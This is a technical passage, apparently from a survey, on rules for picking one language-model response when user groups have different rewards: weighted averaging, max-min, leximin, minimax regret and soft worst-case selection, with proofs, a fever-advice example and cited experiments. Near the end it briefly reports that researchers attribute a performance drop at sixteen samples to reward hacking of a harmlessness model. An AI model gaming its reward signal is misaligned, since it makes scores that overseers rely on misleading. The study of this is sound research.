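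Most pairs of groups lie between these cases. If the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, selecting by group 1's reward raises group 2's expected reward by ρ times as many standard deviations as group 1's. The best of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so at ρ = 0.5 group 2 gains 0.88 standard deviations.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer 400 prompts once each and scored the answers with a reward model. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.98 with correctness, 0.91 with coherence, 0.10 with complexity and −0.16 with verbosity. These correlations are across answers to different prompts, whereas selection compares answers to the same prompt.

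Their second measurement is closer to choosing between samples, because it compares human ratings of two responses to the same prompt, leaving out ties. The more helpful response was the less correct one in 3% of pairs, the less coherent one in 7% and the less complex one in 20%. If the qualities were independent, each figure would be 50%, so choosing for helpfulness also favours complexity, despite the weak correlation. The more helpful response was also the longer one in 77% of pairs, which makes it the wrong choice for a user who wants short answers.

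### When the average is optimal

If the weight wₘ is the probability that the user belongs to group m, the weighted mean Σₘ wₘ rₘ(x, y) is the user's expected reward, so no response in the pool has a higher expected reward than the one averaged selection picks. Choosing at random cannot improve on this, because the expected reward of a random choice is an average of the candidates' expected rewards and cannot exceed the highest one.

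Economists call this expected reward "utilitarian welfare". Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that maximising it is straightforward once the rewards are known. Learning the rewards requires separate reward models, because a single model fitted to pooled comparisons may not rank responses by their average reward.

The same proof covers unknown weights. If the weights W₁, …, W_M vary between users, the expected reward of y is Σₘ E[Wₘ] rₘ(x, y), so a provider needs to know only the M average weights. The averages must be over the users who send that particular prompt, since parents asking about a fever may care more about warnings than the provider's users do in general. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) presents a method that infers a weight vector for each prompt, and includes a proof that such weights outperform fixed ones. Equal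 weights are optimal when the groups are equally likely, but not necessarily otherwise.

Suppose two groups have independent rewards, each expressed as a quantile. The mean of a response's two quantiles exceeds s with probability 2(1 − s)² when s is at least 1/2. Integrating as before gives an expected highest mean of 0.847 among 16 candidates. By symmetry, this is also each group's expected reward when the response with the highest mean is chosen. A similar calculation covers unequal weights.

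| Rule, N = 16 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by group 1's reward | 0.941 | 0.500 |
| Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.617 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.847 | 0.847 |

A weight of just 0.1 raises group 2's expected quantile by 0.117 and lowers group 1's by only 0.006. The pool usually has several candidates that score almost equally well for group 1, and the small weight is enough to choose among them.

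Given the quantiles in the table, selecting for one group beats the equal-weight average only when the system guesses the user's group correctly with a probability above 0.79. If that probability is p, selecting for the guessed group gives the user an expected quantile of 0.941p + 0.5(1 − p), compared with 0.847 for the equal-weight average. An average with weights p and 1 − p does at least as well as either method at any value of p.

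Selection by a weighted average never returns a Pareto-dominated response if every group has a positive weight. If z is at least as good as y for every group and better for at least one, z has the higher weighted mean, so selection cannot return y. Selection by a single reward gives the other groups a weight of zero and loses this guarantee when scores tie. If two responses both score 0.90 for group 3, selection by group 3's reward may return the one that is worse for every other group.

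### How little a high average guarantees

A high average does not rule out a very low reward for one group. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a response has an equal-weight average of a. Its M rewards add up to M·a, and the M − 1 highest add up to at most M − 1, so the lowest satisfies

minₘ rₘ(x, y) ≥ M·a − (M − 1).

Once a is (M − 1)/M or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the bound is uninformative. Response B in the fever example has an average of exactly 2/3 across three groups, so the bound guarantees its worst-off group nothing, although that group actually gets 0.30. With ten groups, even an average of 0.90 allows one group to get zero. No better bound exists, because M − 1 groups can each get 1 while the last gets the rest of the total.

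With unequal weights, the corresponding lower bound for group m is 1 − (1 − a)/wₘ, where a is the weighted average and wₘ is the group's weight. For a group that makes up 10% of users, this bound is above zero only when the weighted average exceeds 0.90.

The rule can also pass over a much more even candidate. If one response has rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and another has 0.66 for all three groups, averaged selection returns the first, although its average is less than 0.01 higher. When the averages are equal, the rule does not distinguish between the candidates. The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, which utilitarian welfare treats as equivalent.

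Son and colleagues observed such a sacrifice when they guided a 2-billion-parameter model by choosing among 16 possible continuations every few words, using predicted scores for five criteria. On the UltraFeedback dataset, selecting by instruction-following alone and selecting by the equal-weight average both raised other scores but lowered the safety score.

The average did better in their test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o rated each response on both criteria, and each comparison with the base model used the lower rating. The equal-weight average won 57.6% of comparisons, and a method that puts more weight on whichever criterion is doing worst won 59.1%. With about a thousand prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence that averaging neglected either criterion.

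Whether such a sacrifice is acceptable depends on the criterion. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates objectives that a system may trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. An average cannot enforce such constraints, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any loss of safety.

### Candidates that no weighting selects

Some reasonable candidates are never selected, whatever the weights. In the fever example, C is not Pareto-dominated, because A is worse than C for groups 2 and 3, B is worse for group 3, and D is worse for groups 1 and 2. Yet no choice of weights gives C the highest weighted average. Comparing C with an even mixture of B and D, meaning a fair coin toss between them, shows why.

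| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Half B, half D | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.60 |

The mixture is at least as good as C for every group, so its weighted mean is at least as high for any weights. This mean is halfway between the means of B and D, so at least one of them does as well as C. The mixture ties with C only if all the weight is on group 3, and then D beats C by 0.90 to 0.60. C therefore never has the highest weighted mean, whatever the weights. The mixture is only a step in this proof, though a system could also choose between B and D by tossing a coin.

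The general condition is that a candidate y wins or ties for first under some weights exactly when no mixture of candidates is strictly better than y for every group. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which gives

max_q minₘ Σᵢ qᵢ [rₘ(yᵢ) − rₘ(y)] = min_w maxᵢ Σₘ wₘ [rₘ(yᵢ) − rₘ(y)],

where q ranges over mixtures of candidates and w over weights. The left side is positive when some mixture is strictly better for every group. The right side is positive when, whatever the weights, some candidate beats y. For C, a mixture of 45% B and 55% D is strictly better for all three groups, with rewards of 0.58, 0.65 and 0.63.

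*ParetoHqD* (2025), a training method for several objectives, is motivated by the same problem. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. When the front curves inward, only its endpoints maximise a weighted sum, so no choice of weights selects the compromises between them. The paper concludes that weighted sums are unsuitable for representing the full range of user preferences.

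That conclusion holds only if some users' preferences are not weighted sums. If a parent's reward is a mixture of the three groups' rewards, B or D is better than C, so a system that knows the weights loses nothing by never returning C. Excluding C matters in two other cases. The parent may need directness, reasons and warnings together, so that a very good explanation does not make up for missing warnings. Or the system may not know the weights, and its designers may want to limit how badly it can fail, which is why max-min selection returns C.

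### Weights from the user or the operator

Averaged selection can weight the same M scores differently for each user. Several methods apply the same idea while the model is generating the response. They need access to the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

An early example is *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), which trains a separate language model for each objective and combines their predictions according to the user's weights. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, replace these language models with small value models, one per objective. A value model predicts the reward that a partly written response will eventually receive. MAVIS adds up the predictions with weights from the user and makes promising continuations more likely. For fixed weights, Son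 and colleagues derive the form of this adjustment for a possible next piece of text z:

new probability of z ∝ base probability of z × exp(λ Σₘ wₘ Vₘ(z)),

where Vₘ is the predicted reward for objective m and λ sets how strongly the predictions count. If B, C and D were three possible continuations with accurate predictions, this rule could still return C, because it only changes the odds. But for any weights, it would increase the probability of B or D by a larger factor than that of C.

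Carleton and colleagues tested combinations of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They report better trade-offs than those from methods that train a model for each objective and combine the models afterwards, or from a single value model that takes the user's weights as an input. The benchmark site Wizwand lists win rates for MAVIS of 67.5% on one dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness and 52% on another, but does not identify what MAVIS was compared with.

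Other researchers prefer a single reward model that takes the weights as an input. *PARM* (2025) argues that separately trained reward models can conflict when a system adds up their outputs, so that the response misses the preference the user asked for, and that running all of them at every step takes a lot of compute. *UniARM* (2026) also uses one reward model and keeps the base model fixed. When selecting among finished responses, however, separate models allow the weights to change without scoring the pool again.

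A weight's effect on a response is hard to predict from its numerical value. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a user asks for a sexually explicit scene between two adults. With a harmlessness weight of 0.8, the trained model simply refuses. At 0.5, it also refuses but offers to write a romantic scene instead. When asked for advice about a friendship, the model gives the same basic advice at both weights, but in different tones.

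An operator can measure the number's effects instead of interpreting it. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how Pinterest does this for recommendations. Engineers vary one weight between two kinds of engagement and measure the results at each setting, and stakeholders then choose among the trade-offs. This works for a company-wide setting, but an individual user cannot run such a test before asking a question.

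Some methods spare the user from having to set exact weights. In *Self-Guided Alignment*, Wang, Liu and colleagues train a model to predict the user's implicit preferences instead of asking for scores. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe letting people choose which objective to give a preference on, and learning the weights from those choices. *MATO* (2026) starts from the user's weights and adjusts them during generation, raising the weights of neglected objectives. A parameter limits how far the weights can move.

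### When the weights are wrong

Small errors in the weights cause only small losses. Let w be the correct weights, w′ the weights used, y* the best candidate under w and y′ the one returned. Write d for the list of reward differences rₘ(y*) − rₘ(y′). Since y′ wins under w′, Σₘ w′ₘ dₘ ≤ 0. The user's loss is therefore

Σₘ wₘ dₘ ≤ Σₘ (wₘ − w′ₘ) dₘ ≤ Σₘ |wₘ − w′ₘ|,

where the last step uses the fact that each difference lies between −1 and 1.

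Suppose a parent gives warnings a weight of 0.45 and the system gives them 0.40, and both split the rest evenly. The system returns B, worth 0.60 to this parent, instead of D, worth 0.64. The loss is 0.04, within the bound of 0.10. A large error in the weights can cause a much larger loss. If the correct weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the system swaps the first and last, it returns B, worth 0.47, instead of D, worth 0.76, a loss of 0.29.

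When the weights are nearly right, the user's loss is small, but the effect on a single group may be large. If groups 1 and 2 have equal weights, the choice switches from B to D when group 3's weight passes 0.415. This raises group 3's reward from 0.30 to 0.90 and lowers group 2's from 0.90 to 0.45. C is the only candidate with rewards in between, and no setting of the weights selects it.

The bound also means that a few weight vectors can serve many users. With two groups, ten vectors that give group 1 a weight of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 keep the loss to at most 0.10 for every possible user. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) develops this idea for trained models, covering the range of user weights with a small portfolio of them. Tsoi and Dönmez found that using the trained model with the nearest weight helped, but did not consistently match a model trained for the exact weight.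 Averaged selection can use the exact weight without extra computation.

### The case for averaging

The average reflects how many people want each response. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives an example with three people and two options. Two people get 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, and the third person gets the reverse. The first option has the higher total, 2 against 1, but the lowest reward is 0 for both, so the two options tie on the minimum. With the 70%, 20% and 10% shares from the fever example, returning C instead of B raises group 3's reward by 0.30 but lowers the average reward across all parents by about 0.22.

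Averaging also limits each group's influence. When group m's reward for a response changes, the average changes by only wₘ times as much, whereas the minimum can change by the full amount. A group with 1% of the weight can therefore change the choice only when the responses' averages are otherwise close. Under max-min selection, a group that dislikes nearly every response can determine the choice for every prompt. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a study of how to distribute resources while protecting personal data, maximises the sum partly because one person with a welfare of zero makes the minimum zero, regardless of everyone else's welfare.

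Some of this unfairness can even out over many prompts. With 16 candidates and rewards expressed as quantiles, two equally weighted groups with independent rewards each average 0.847 in the long run, although one may do badly on a given prompt. The unfairness does not even out when the same group loses each time. If 51% of users rank responses in exactly the opposite order to the other 49%, selecting by the average reward returns the larger group's favourite on every prompt, and the smaller group's expected quantile is 1/17 however many prompts its members send.

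## Max-min selection and what it guarantees

Max-min selection protects a minority whose preferences averaging would always override. Suppose again that 51% of users rank responses in exactly the opposite order from the other 49%. Max-min selection returns the candidate nearest the middle of both rankings, so each group has an expected quantile of 0.50. Compared with averaging, this raises the smaller group's quantile from 0.06 and lowers the average over all users only slightly, from 0.51.

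### The guarantee

Suppose the user's reward is a mixture Σₘ wₘ rₘ(x, y) and nobody knows the weights. The reward that a response y is certain to give is the lowest value the mixture can take:

G(y) = min_w Σₘ wₘ rₘ(x, y).

The weights are at least zero and add up to 1, so the mixture cannot fall below the lowest of the M rewards. It equals the lowest reward when all the weight is on the group that receives it. Therefore G(y) = minₘ rₘ(x, y), and the candidate with the highest minimum has the highest guaranteed reward. In the fever example, the guaranteed rewards are 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for D.

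No rule that returns one fixed response from the pool can guarantee more than max-min selection, which guarantees s*, the highest minimum reward of any candidate. Any other candidate z has a lowest reward of at most s*, and a user who puts all the weight on the group with that lowest reward receives exactly that amount. A random choice can guarantee more in expectation, as a coin toss between B and D does. Because the worst-case user belongs to a single group, the proof also holds when each user belongs to one unknown group.

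*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* uses the same identity in training. It writes the loss of the worst-off group as the loss under the worst possible group weights, which turns training into a game between the language model and an opponent that chooses the weights.

Max-min selection guarantees a minimum reward, but a user may still miss a much better response. The parent with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.54 from C but would get 0.78 from B. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains models to produce varied sets of responses, calls a response "supported" if some weighting makes it the single best one. If a system can return a large enough set and the user takes the best response, an optimal set must contain every supported response. In the fever example, these are A, B and D. The set could leave out C, the max-min choice, which is valuable only because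 the system must choose one response before it knows the weights.

A response with a high minimum reward can still serve the reward functions unequally. Max-min selection would choose a response with rewards of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90 over one with 0.49 on all three, because its lowest reward is higher. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies the same rule before responses are sampled, to a fixed pool of system prompts (standing instructions for a model). It warns that the prompt with the best worst-case result may still give some groups noticeably poorer answers than others.

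### More samples and more groups

Adding responses to the pool never lowers the highest minimum reward, because the old candidates remain available. When groups are added, the highest minimum either stays the same or falls, because each response then has more rewards that could be the lowest. The number of extra samples needed to offset added groups depends on how the groups' preferences are related.

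If the M groups' rewards are independent, one sample falls in the top fraction q for every group with probability q^M. At least one of N samples does so with probability

1 − (1 − q^M)ᴺ.

With five groups, a sample is in every group's better half with probability 1/32, so it takes 95 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one such sample. For the same chance, the number is 5 for one group, 11 for two, and 3,067 for ten.

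The expected quantile of the worst-off group follows from a similar argument. A response's lowest quantile exceeds t with probability (1 − t)^M, so the highest of N such minimums stays at or below t with probability [1 − (1 − t)^M]ᴺ. Integrating, with s = 1 − t, gives

1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − s^M)ᴺ ds = 1 − [M/(M + 1)] × [2M/(2M + 1)] × … × [NM/(NM + 1)].

For two groups and 16 samples, the product is (2/3)(4/5)…(32/33) = 0.217, and the expected quantile is 0.78.

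| Groups | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

With five independent groups and 16 samples, the worst-off group can expect a response slightly below its own median. The gap between that group's expected quantile and the maximum of 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/M), where N is the number of samples and M is the number of groups. Halving the gap takes about four times as many samples for two groups and 32 times as many for five.

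Selecting by group 1's reward alone gives much less protection. If u is group 1's quantile for the chosen response, group 2's quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the lower of the two averages u − u²/2. For the best of 16 samples, u averages 16/17 and u² averages 16/18, so the lower quantile averages 16/17 − 8/18, or about 0.50.

The equal-weight average comes much closer. For a response whose mean quantile is a, where a is at least 1/2, group 1's quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between 2a − 1 and 1, so the lower quantile is on average (1 − a)/2 below the mean. The best mean among 16 candidates averages 0.847, so the selected response's lower quantile averages 0.770.

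| Rule, two independent groups, N = 16 | Mean of the two quantiles | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by group 1's reward | 0.721 | 0.497 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.847 | 0.770 |
| Max-min selection | 0.838 | 0.783 |

In this setting, max-min selection improves the worst-off group's result by 0.013 and lowers the average by 0.009. An experiment would need a large sample to detect either difference.

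The minimum is easier to raise when groups agree. If two groups give a response the same quantile half the time and independent quantiles otherwise, the worst-off group's expected quantile with 16 samples is 0.90. If they always agree, it is 0.94, the same as for a single group. When two groups rank responses in opposite order, their quantiles add up to 1, so the lower one cannot exceed 0.50 however many samples are drawn. With 16 samples, it already averages 0.47. In general, if M rewards always add up to 1, the lowest is at most 1/M.

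Son and colleagues tested the effect of adding objectives by having a model write one-sentence comments on everyday situations. A second model scored how well each comment supported values such as autonomy, justice and compassion. As the number of values rose to ten, worst-case reward fell, both for equal weights and for their method, which softens the minimum and applies it several words at a time. When they added the values in the reverse order, worst-case reward was already lower with the first two. They suggest that a few values were especially hard to satisfy, so the decline may depend on which values are included as well as how many.

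### The guarantee is relative to the pool

Max-min selection returns the candidate with the highest minimum reward across groups, but that minimum may be far below the best the base model could have produced. If every candidate in the pool gives each group a reward of 0.01, the rule returns one of them, even if another draw would have given every group a reward of 1. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proves that restricting the set of available statements can similarly reduce the best achievable product of two people's expected rewards by any factor, because the restriction may remove the statements that both people value.

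Huang and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that any method of this kind depends on how much probability the base model gives to good responses. If the responses that serve every group have a total probability of p, a pool needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of containing one. At p = 1/1,000, that is about 3,000 samples.

Searching while the model writes can improve the worst-case score more than sampling complete responses. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tests this on statements meant to reflect several people's opinions. To score a statement for each person, it gives an 8-billion-parameter model that person's opinion as an instruction and measures the statement's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the statement a lower probability. The worst-off person is the one with the highest perplexity. Choosing the best of four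 complete statements gave a worst-case perplexity of 6.35, averaged over three scenarios. Beam search, which extends several partial statements at once and keeps the most promising, gave 2.87. The paper uses the same measure to select and evaluate statements, so people might not find the beam search statements that much better.

Son and colleagues report a similar gain for helpfulness and harmlessness. When their method chose among complete responses, worst-case reward rose from 0.46 with two candidates to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.80 with four, eight and sixteen. When it chose every 16 tokens instead, worst-case reward reached 0.95 with only four candidates at each step. But with 16 candidates, choosing every 16 tokens took 3.3 seconds per 100 tokens generated, compared with 1.0 for choosing among complete responses.

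### The price in average reward

Max-min selection can give up almost all the average reward for a tiny gain to the worst-off group. Suppose the pool has two candidates, one with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for three groups and the other with a reward of 0.01 for each group. Max-min selection returns the second, which raises the worst-off group's reward by 0.01 and lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.01. Averaged selection returns the first, which leaves one group with a reward of 0. *Group Robust Preference Optimization* acknowledges that in training, too, the max-min objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance.

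The loss can be this large only when no candidate serves everyone well. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The candidate with the highest average has a lowest reward of at most s*, and its other rewards are at most 1, so its average is at most (M − 1 + s*)/M. The max-min choice has an average of at least s*. The loss of average reward is therefore at most

(M − 1 + s*)/M − s* = (1 − 1/M)(1 − s*).

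In the fever example, s* is 0.50 and the bound is 0.33, while the actual loss from returning C instead of B is 0.12. With three groups and a highest minimum of 0.90, the loss from max-min selection is at most 0.07.

### Ties and the leximin repair

Max-min selection never returns a response that is strictly worse for every group than another candidate, because the other candidate would have a higher minimum. But it can return a Pareto-dominated response when two candidates tie on the minimum. Ties are rare when reward models give scores with many decimal places but common when a judge gives whole-number grades.

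For example, if we round every score in the fever case to the nearest 0.25, C scores 0.50 for all three groups, and D scores 0.50 for groups 1 and 2 and 1.00 for group 3. C and D tie for the highest minimum, so max-min selection may return C, even though on these rounded scores D is just as good for the first two groups and much better for the third.

Leximin fixes this by comparing the candidates' lowest rewards first, then their second-lowest if those tie, and so on. On the rounded grades, it returns D. It keeps the max-min guarantee because it only chooses among candidates that share the highest minimum.

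Leximin never returns a Pareto-dominated response. Suppose candidate z is at least as good as candidate y for every group and better for one. When each candidate's rewards are sorted from lowest to highest, z's list is at least as high as y's at every position and higher at some position. At the first position where the lists differ, z's reward is higher, so leximin ranks z above y.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) calls the strict minimum extreme and gives a related formula that can relax it. The formula multiplies the i-th lowest reward by αⁱ and adds up the results. If α is between 0 and 1 and small enough, it ranks responses in the same order as leximin. For grades 0.25 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, any α up to 0.2 works, because a gain of one grade at position i adds at least 0.25αⁱ to the sum, while losses at all later positions together subtract less than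 αⁱ × α/(1 − α), which is at most 0.25αⁱ.

### Minimax regret as an alternative

A user may care less about a guaranteed level of reward than about how much better another candidate would have been. For a user with weights w, the regret from y is the gap between y's value and that of the user's best candidate. Its largest possible value is

max_w maxⱼ Σₘ wₘ [rₘ(x, yⱼ) − rₘ(x, y)] = maxₘ [maxⱼ rₘ(x, yⱼ) − rₘ(x, y)].

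The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on its largest term. The minimax regret over the M groups is therefore also the minimax regret over all mixtures of them.

| Candidate | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Regret, group 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
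| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Minimax regret and max-min selection both return C, so for any mixture of the three groups, C's value is at least 0.50 and no other candidate's value is more than 0.40 higher.

The rules have different thresholds for choosing the candidate (e, e, e) over the candidate (1, 1, 0). Max-min selection chooses it when e exceeds 0, minimax regret when e exceeds 1/2, and averaged selection when e exceeds 2/3. The threshold for minimax regret is 1/2 because the largest regret is e for (1, 1, 0), since group 3 could have gained e, and 1 − e for (e, e, e). With ten groups, nine of which get 1 from the uneven candidate, the threshold for averaging rises to 0.90, while the other two stay the same.

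At e = 0.49, minimax regret still gives group 3 a reward of 0 when it could have had almost 0.5. This may be hard to defend if a reward of 0 means a dangerous answer. Minimax regret suits cases where low rewards mean only that a group is hard to please.

### Experiments with the rule

The max-min rule predates its use with language models. Systems that recommend a film or a restaurant to a group of people use it under the name "Least Misery", which *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) defines as recommending the item whose lowest rating is highest. The whole group receives the recommended item, whereas a chatbot's response goes to one user whose group is unknown.

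*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was an early application of max-min selection to language-model samples. The researchers asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model then wrote 16 candidate consensus statements, and a reward model used each person's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each statement. The researchers could then select the statement with the highest average, product or minimum of these predictions. They called the minimum Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by the position of its worst-off members.

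Selection by the average already helped dissenters. On questions that divided the participants, everyone at least slightly agreed with the chosen statement 41% of the time, compared with 32% for the same model without selection. A separate experiment compared the three selection rules using the participants' own ratings and found no reliable advantage for any rule. In the one comparison whose confidence interval excluded chance, the statement chosen by the average had a higher minimum rating than the one chosen by the minimum. This is weak evidence against max-min selection, because the experiment made nine such comparisons and one could easily stand out by luck. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules produced similar results because selecting by the average had already raised the lowest ratings. The small difference calculated for two independent groups is consistent with this explanation.

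In 2024, Yoon and colleagues applied the max-min rule to criteria with unknown weights. They used best-of-K sampling to demonstrate the properties of the max-min objective and left more practical algorithms to future work.

Son and colleagues, from the same team, later compared the plain rule with the average, this time selecting among K complete responses. They used the same GPT-4o test of helpfulness and harmlessness as before, in which the response whose lower rating is higher wins. The table gives the percentage of wins against the base model.

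| Score used for selection | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two rewards | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Equal-weight average | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Harmlessness alone | 52.3 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Helpfulness alone | 54.9 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 |

Max-min selection did worse than averaging at every pool size on the measure it is meant to improve. The differences at K = 2 and K = 4 are too small to mean much. At K = 16, the 4.4-point gap is about two standard errors if the two sets of comparisons are independent.

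Son and colleagues attribute the decline at K = 16 to reward hacking of the harmlessness model. The scale of the scores may also have contributed. They describe normalising the scores for another dataset but not for this one, and their own method concentrated on harmlessness, the lower reward. If the harmlessness score is usually lower, max-min selection mostly ignores helpfulness, which would explain why the two rules gave similar results. Taking the minimum also tends to pick out scores that are mistakenly low.

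When the reward models themselves were the judges, by contrast, the softened method reached a worst-case reward of 0.80 when choosing among 16 complete responses, compared with 0.71 for equal weights. The guarantee holds for the scores the rule receives, so doing well on them does not show that they match another judge's view of the worst criterion.

In another test, Son and colleagues removed safety from a set of five objectives, leaving four that were positively correlated. Their method then had a higher average reward than equal weighting on each of the four. This could not happen if both methods chose from the same complete responses using exact scores, because equal weighting by definition picks the response with the highest mean reward. The gain must come from choosing piece by piece or from errors in the predicted rewards, so it is not evidence that max-min selection raises every reward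 in best-of-N.

### Can one group veto a response?

Critics of max-min selection object that it gives a single group too much power. In the fever example, the fourth group, which dislikes nearly all medical advice from a machine, changed the choice from C to A. The switch raised this group's reward by 0.10 but lowered group 2's by 0.30 and group 3's by 0.40. The rule also ignores group size, so the result is the same whether the fourth group contains 1% of parents or half of them.

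For some criteria, a low score is meant to block a response. Son and colleagues motivate their method with safety, which they say a system should never neglect, though they also want to avoid responses so cautious that they contain no information. But max-min selection treats all criteria alike, so a low score for conciseness can block a response just as a low score for safety can.

A floor lets a group block only the responses that serve it badly. A developer can set a minimum acceptable reward, discard the candidates that fall below it for any group, and choose among the rest by average reward. With a floor of 0.35 for the original three groups, C and D remain and the rule returns D. If the fourth group joins, no candidate meets the floor for that group, so the developer has to waive the floor for it or lower the floor for everyone. Setting the floor also requires that a given score mean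 the same thing for each group.

Another reply is to give larger groups stronger claims. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for systems that show several responses at once, entitling each group to a share of the responses proportional to its size. A group with a tenth of the users could claim one response in ten. When the system returns only one response, only the users as a whole have such a claim. They can object if, for some reward t, another candidate gives every user at least t and the chosen one gives every user less than t. All four fever responses pass this test, so it removes the veto but gives a minority hardly any protection.

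Known group sizes also weaken the case for max-min selection, because averaging the rewards, weighted by group size, then gives the highest expected reward. Letting one group veto a response is easier to justify when the weights are unknown, or when the response would seriously harm that group's members.

A developer can also limit which groups count, for example by testing whether a group's scores differ enough between candidates for the choice to matter to it. Minimax regret applies a version of this test automatically. The fourth group's regrets are 0.00, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, all too small to change any candidate's largest regret, so the rule still returns C. But minimax regret gives more influence to groups with widely spread scores, so raters who want more influence have a reason to exaggerate. Excluding a group by hand avoids this, but leaves its members with no guarantee.

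## Rules between the average and the worst case

Averaging can select a response that gives one group almost no reward, while max-min selection can let one group's low score decide the choice. Rules in between either give low rewards extra weight or limit how low a reward may fall, while still letting the other rewards affect the choice.

### The soft worst case

The soft worst case of a response y is

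S_g(y) = −(1/g) log [(1/M) Σₘ exp(−g rₘ(x, y))],

where g is a positive number. The lowest rewards give the largest values of exp(−g rₘ), so they count most, and increasingly so as g grows. The rule returns the candidate with the highest S_g. In the fever example, the values are:

| Candidate | Average | g = 1 | g = 3 | g = 10 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
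| B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The choice moves from B to C near g = 3.3.

When g is close to 0, exp(−g r) is approximately 1 − g r, so the mean of the exponentials is approximately 1 − g r̄, where r̄ is the average reward, and S_g approaches r̄ as g approaches 0. A closer approximation for small g is r̄ minus g/2 times the variance of the M rewards, so a small g penalises disagreement between groups.

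For large g, let r_min be the response's lowest reward. The largest of the M exponentials is exp(−g r_min), so their mean lies between exp(−g r_min)/M and exp(−g r_min). Taking logarithms and dividing by −g gives

r_min ≤ S_g(y) ≤ r_min + (log M)/g.

With three groups and g = 10, the soft worst case is at most 0.11 above the minimum. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proves the limits for large g in the same way, for a model's errors on its training examples. According to *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), statisticians and information theorists have studied variants of the formula extensively, but it is not widely used in machine learning. Planners can use the formula to decide where to put public facilities. In *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024), it ranges from residents' average distance to the longest distance, and its parameter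 measures aversion to inequality.

### Unknown weights with a penalty

The soft worst case is also a worst expected reward over unknown weights. If u stands for equal weights, then

S_g(y) = min_w [Σₘ wₘ rₘ(x, y) + (1/g) KL(w ‖ u)],

where KL(w ‖ u) = Σₘ wₘ log(M wₘ) measures how far the weights w are from equal. *DARC* gives this result for a set of reward models. To prove it, let w*ₘ = exp(−g rₘ)/Σₖ exp(−g rₖ). Solving for rₘ and substituting into the bracket turns the bracket into S_g(y) + (1/g) KL(w ‖ w*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is S_g(y), at w = w*.

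For B at g = 3, the worst weights are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72. They give an expected reward of 0.45, and the penalty adds 0.11, for a total of 0.56. Without the penalty, all the weight would go to group 3, as in max-min selection.

A user with weights w therefore gets at least S_g(y) − (1/g) KL(w ‖ u). This guarantee is strongest for users whose weights are nearly equal and weakest for a user who belongs to a single group, for whom the KL divergence is log M.

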